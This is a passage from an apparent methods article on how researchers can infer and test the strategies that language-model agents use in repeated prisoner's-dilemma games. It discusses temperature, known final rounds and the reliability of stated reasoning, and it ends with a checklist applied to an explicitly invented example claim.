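An agent that forgives a defection 70 per cent of the time at temperature 1 would forgive 84 per cent of the time at 0.5 and always at 0. Because the rate depends partly on the temperature, a researcher should repeat the test at two or three temperatures before treating the rate as part of a strategy. Setting the temperature to zero does not remove all randomness. Pal and colleagues did so for Llama, and it still gave different answers to the same question.

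Tewolde and colleagues instead let agents submit a probability for each action, and a program drew the move from those probabilities. This separates the randomness an agent specifies from the randomness of its wording, but works only if the agent can state sensible probabilities.

A known last round can also produce defections that look unexplained, as it did with GPT-5. When Pal and colleagues said that the game would last "at least ten rounds" instead of exactly ten, GPT-5 cooperated throughout. Another check is to announce fourteen rounds instead of ten. Defection caused by the known ending will move to round 14, while defection in response to the opponent's moves will stay in the same round.

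Replacing the fixed length with a stated chance of ending is riskier, because merely mentioning that chance can change how agents play. GPT-4 defected in every round when Akata and colleagues told it that the game might end, even with a very small probability, but the newer models that Pal and colleagues tested kept cooperating. A researcher who still wants a random ending can keep the games equally long, as Tewolde and colleagues did. They told agents that each round had an 80 per cent chance of leading to another, ran every game for 15 rounds, and gave later rounds less weight in the scores.

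### The agent's stated reasons

Many language models write out their reasoning before they choose, so researchers might look there for the rule behind the choice. Tewolde and colleagues classified such reasoning on a large scale by having GPT-5.2 mark which of 15 predefined justifications each text contained. A text could contain several. The most common justifications for cooperating were maximising one's own payoff and focusing on strategic equilibrium, which means choosing a move that is a best reply to what the others will do.

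This method has the same weakness as the strategy classifier, because it has no category for reasons missing from its list. GPT-5.2 was also judging its own reasoning alongside that of other models. The most common reasons are too general to identify a rule, since the aim of maximising one's own points could lead to Tit-for-Tat, Grim Trigger or Always Defect, depending on what the agent expects from its opponent.

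It is harder to tell whether the reason an agent writes down produced its move. Labels on a text cannot settle this, and some of Tewolde and colleagues' results suggest caution. GPT-4o sometimes worked out that one action was best whatever the others did, then submitted a random mixture of actions to "stay unpredictable". That last remark accounts for the move, so the explanation is not clearly false, but a reader who stopped at the analysis would have predicted the wrong action. Gemini 3 Flash performed about equally well with its reasoning switched on and when instructed to answer without any, so at least in that model, good play did not depend on written reasons.

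A researcher can test the link between an agent's stated reasons and its moves by scaling the payoffs. If the agent cooperates far more when the payoffs are a hundred times larger, but gives the same reasons at both scales, then those reasons leave out something that affects its choice. The researcher could also edit the reasoning, for example by replacing "I will forgive one defection" with "I will never forgive", and see whether the move changes to match. The results would apply only to agents that reason in writing. Pal and colleagues told their models to give no explanation, and asking the same models for reasons might have changed how they played.

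An agent's stated reasons are still a good source of candidate rules. An agent that writes "they have cooperated three times, so I can risk a defection" has suggested a precise rule that researchers might not have thought to test. They can turn it into a program, register its predictions and run new games. The moves in those games, rather than the agent's explanation, are the evidence for or against the rule.

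### A checklist applied to an invented claim

The paper, agent and numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a paper reports a new strategy called Count-to-Three. The agent plays Tit-for-Tat, except that after the opponent cooperates three times in a row, it defects once and starts counting again. Against a constant cooperator, it defects in rounds 4, 7 and 10. The closest competing explanation is therefore that the agent plays Tit-for-Tat with extra defections scheduled for those rounds, without counting cooperations.

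To distinguish Count-to-Three from the scheduled version, the researchers used an opponent that defects only in round 2. Against this opponent, Count-to-Three defects in rounds 3, 6 and 9, and the scheduled version defects in rounds 3, 4, 7 and 10. The rules differ in five rounds, so 100 games give 500 decisions on which they differ.

| Question for the reader | What the invented paper reports | Assessment |
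|---|---|---|
| Did the researchers register an explicit rule before the new games? | They deposited a program, its predicted moves and a pass mark of 75 per cent agreement | Sound |
| Did the new games separate the rule from its nearest rival? | 430 of the 500 decisions (86 per cent) fit Count-to-Three and 70 fit the schedule | Strong support |
| Could Tit-for-Tat with slips explain the play? | The agent defected 164 times out of 200 in rounds 6 and 9, where 10 per cent noise predicts 20 | No |
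| Did they search the published strategies? | They compared the rule with the four canonical strategies only | Novelty unproven |
| Does the rule survive equivalent changes? | Agreement is 84 per cent with swapped labels, 81 per cent with a new story, 85 per cent with payoffs ten times larger and 55 per cent with payoffs ten times smaller | Fails at small payoffs |
| Do the recorded moves reproduce the payoffs? | Yes, in every game | Sound |
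| How many moves are defaults? | The program recorded 3 unreadable replies out of 1,000 as defections | Too few to matter |
| Did they fix the model version and repeat the test? | They used a dated version, and a second batch a month later gave 83 per cent | Sound |
| Did they vary the temperature? | They used temperature 1 only | Unknown |
| Could a known last round explain the play? | They announced ten rounds, but the agent cooperated in round 10 in 88 of 100 games, as the rule predicts | No |
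| Do they rely on stated reasons? | The agent mentioned counting in 12 of 100 games | Little weight either way |

These results would justify saying that this version of the model follows Count-to-Three in most of the decisions that distinguish that strategy from a fixed schedule, at temperature 1 and with payoffs at the original scale or ten times larger. Calling the strategy new would also require comparing it with the published tournament programs. The results would not support a general claim that language models probe their opponents for weakness, because they come from one model under a handful of prompts.
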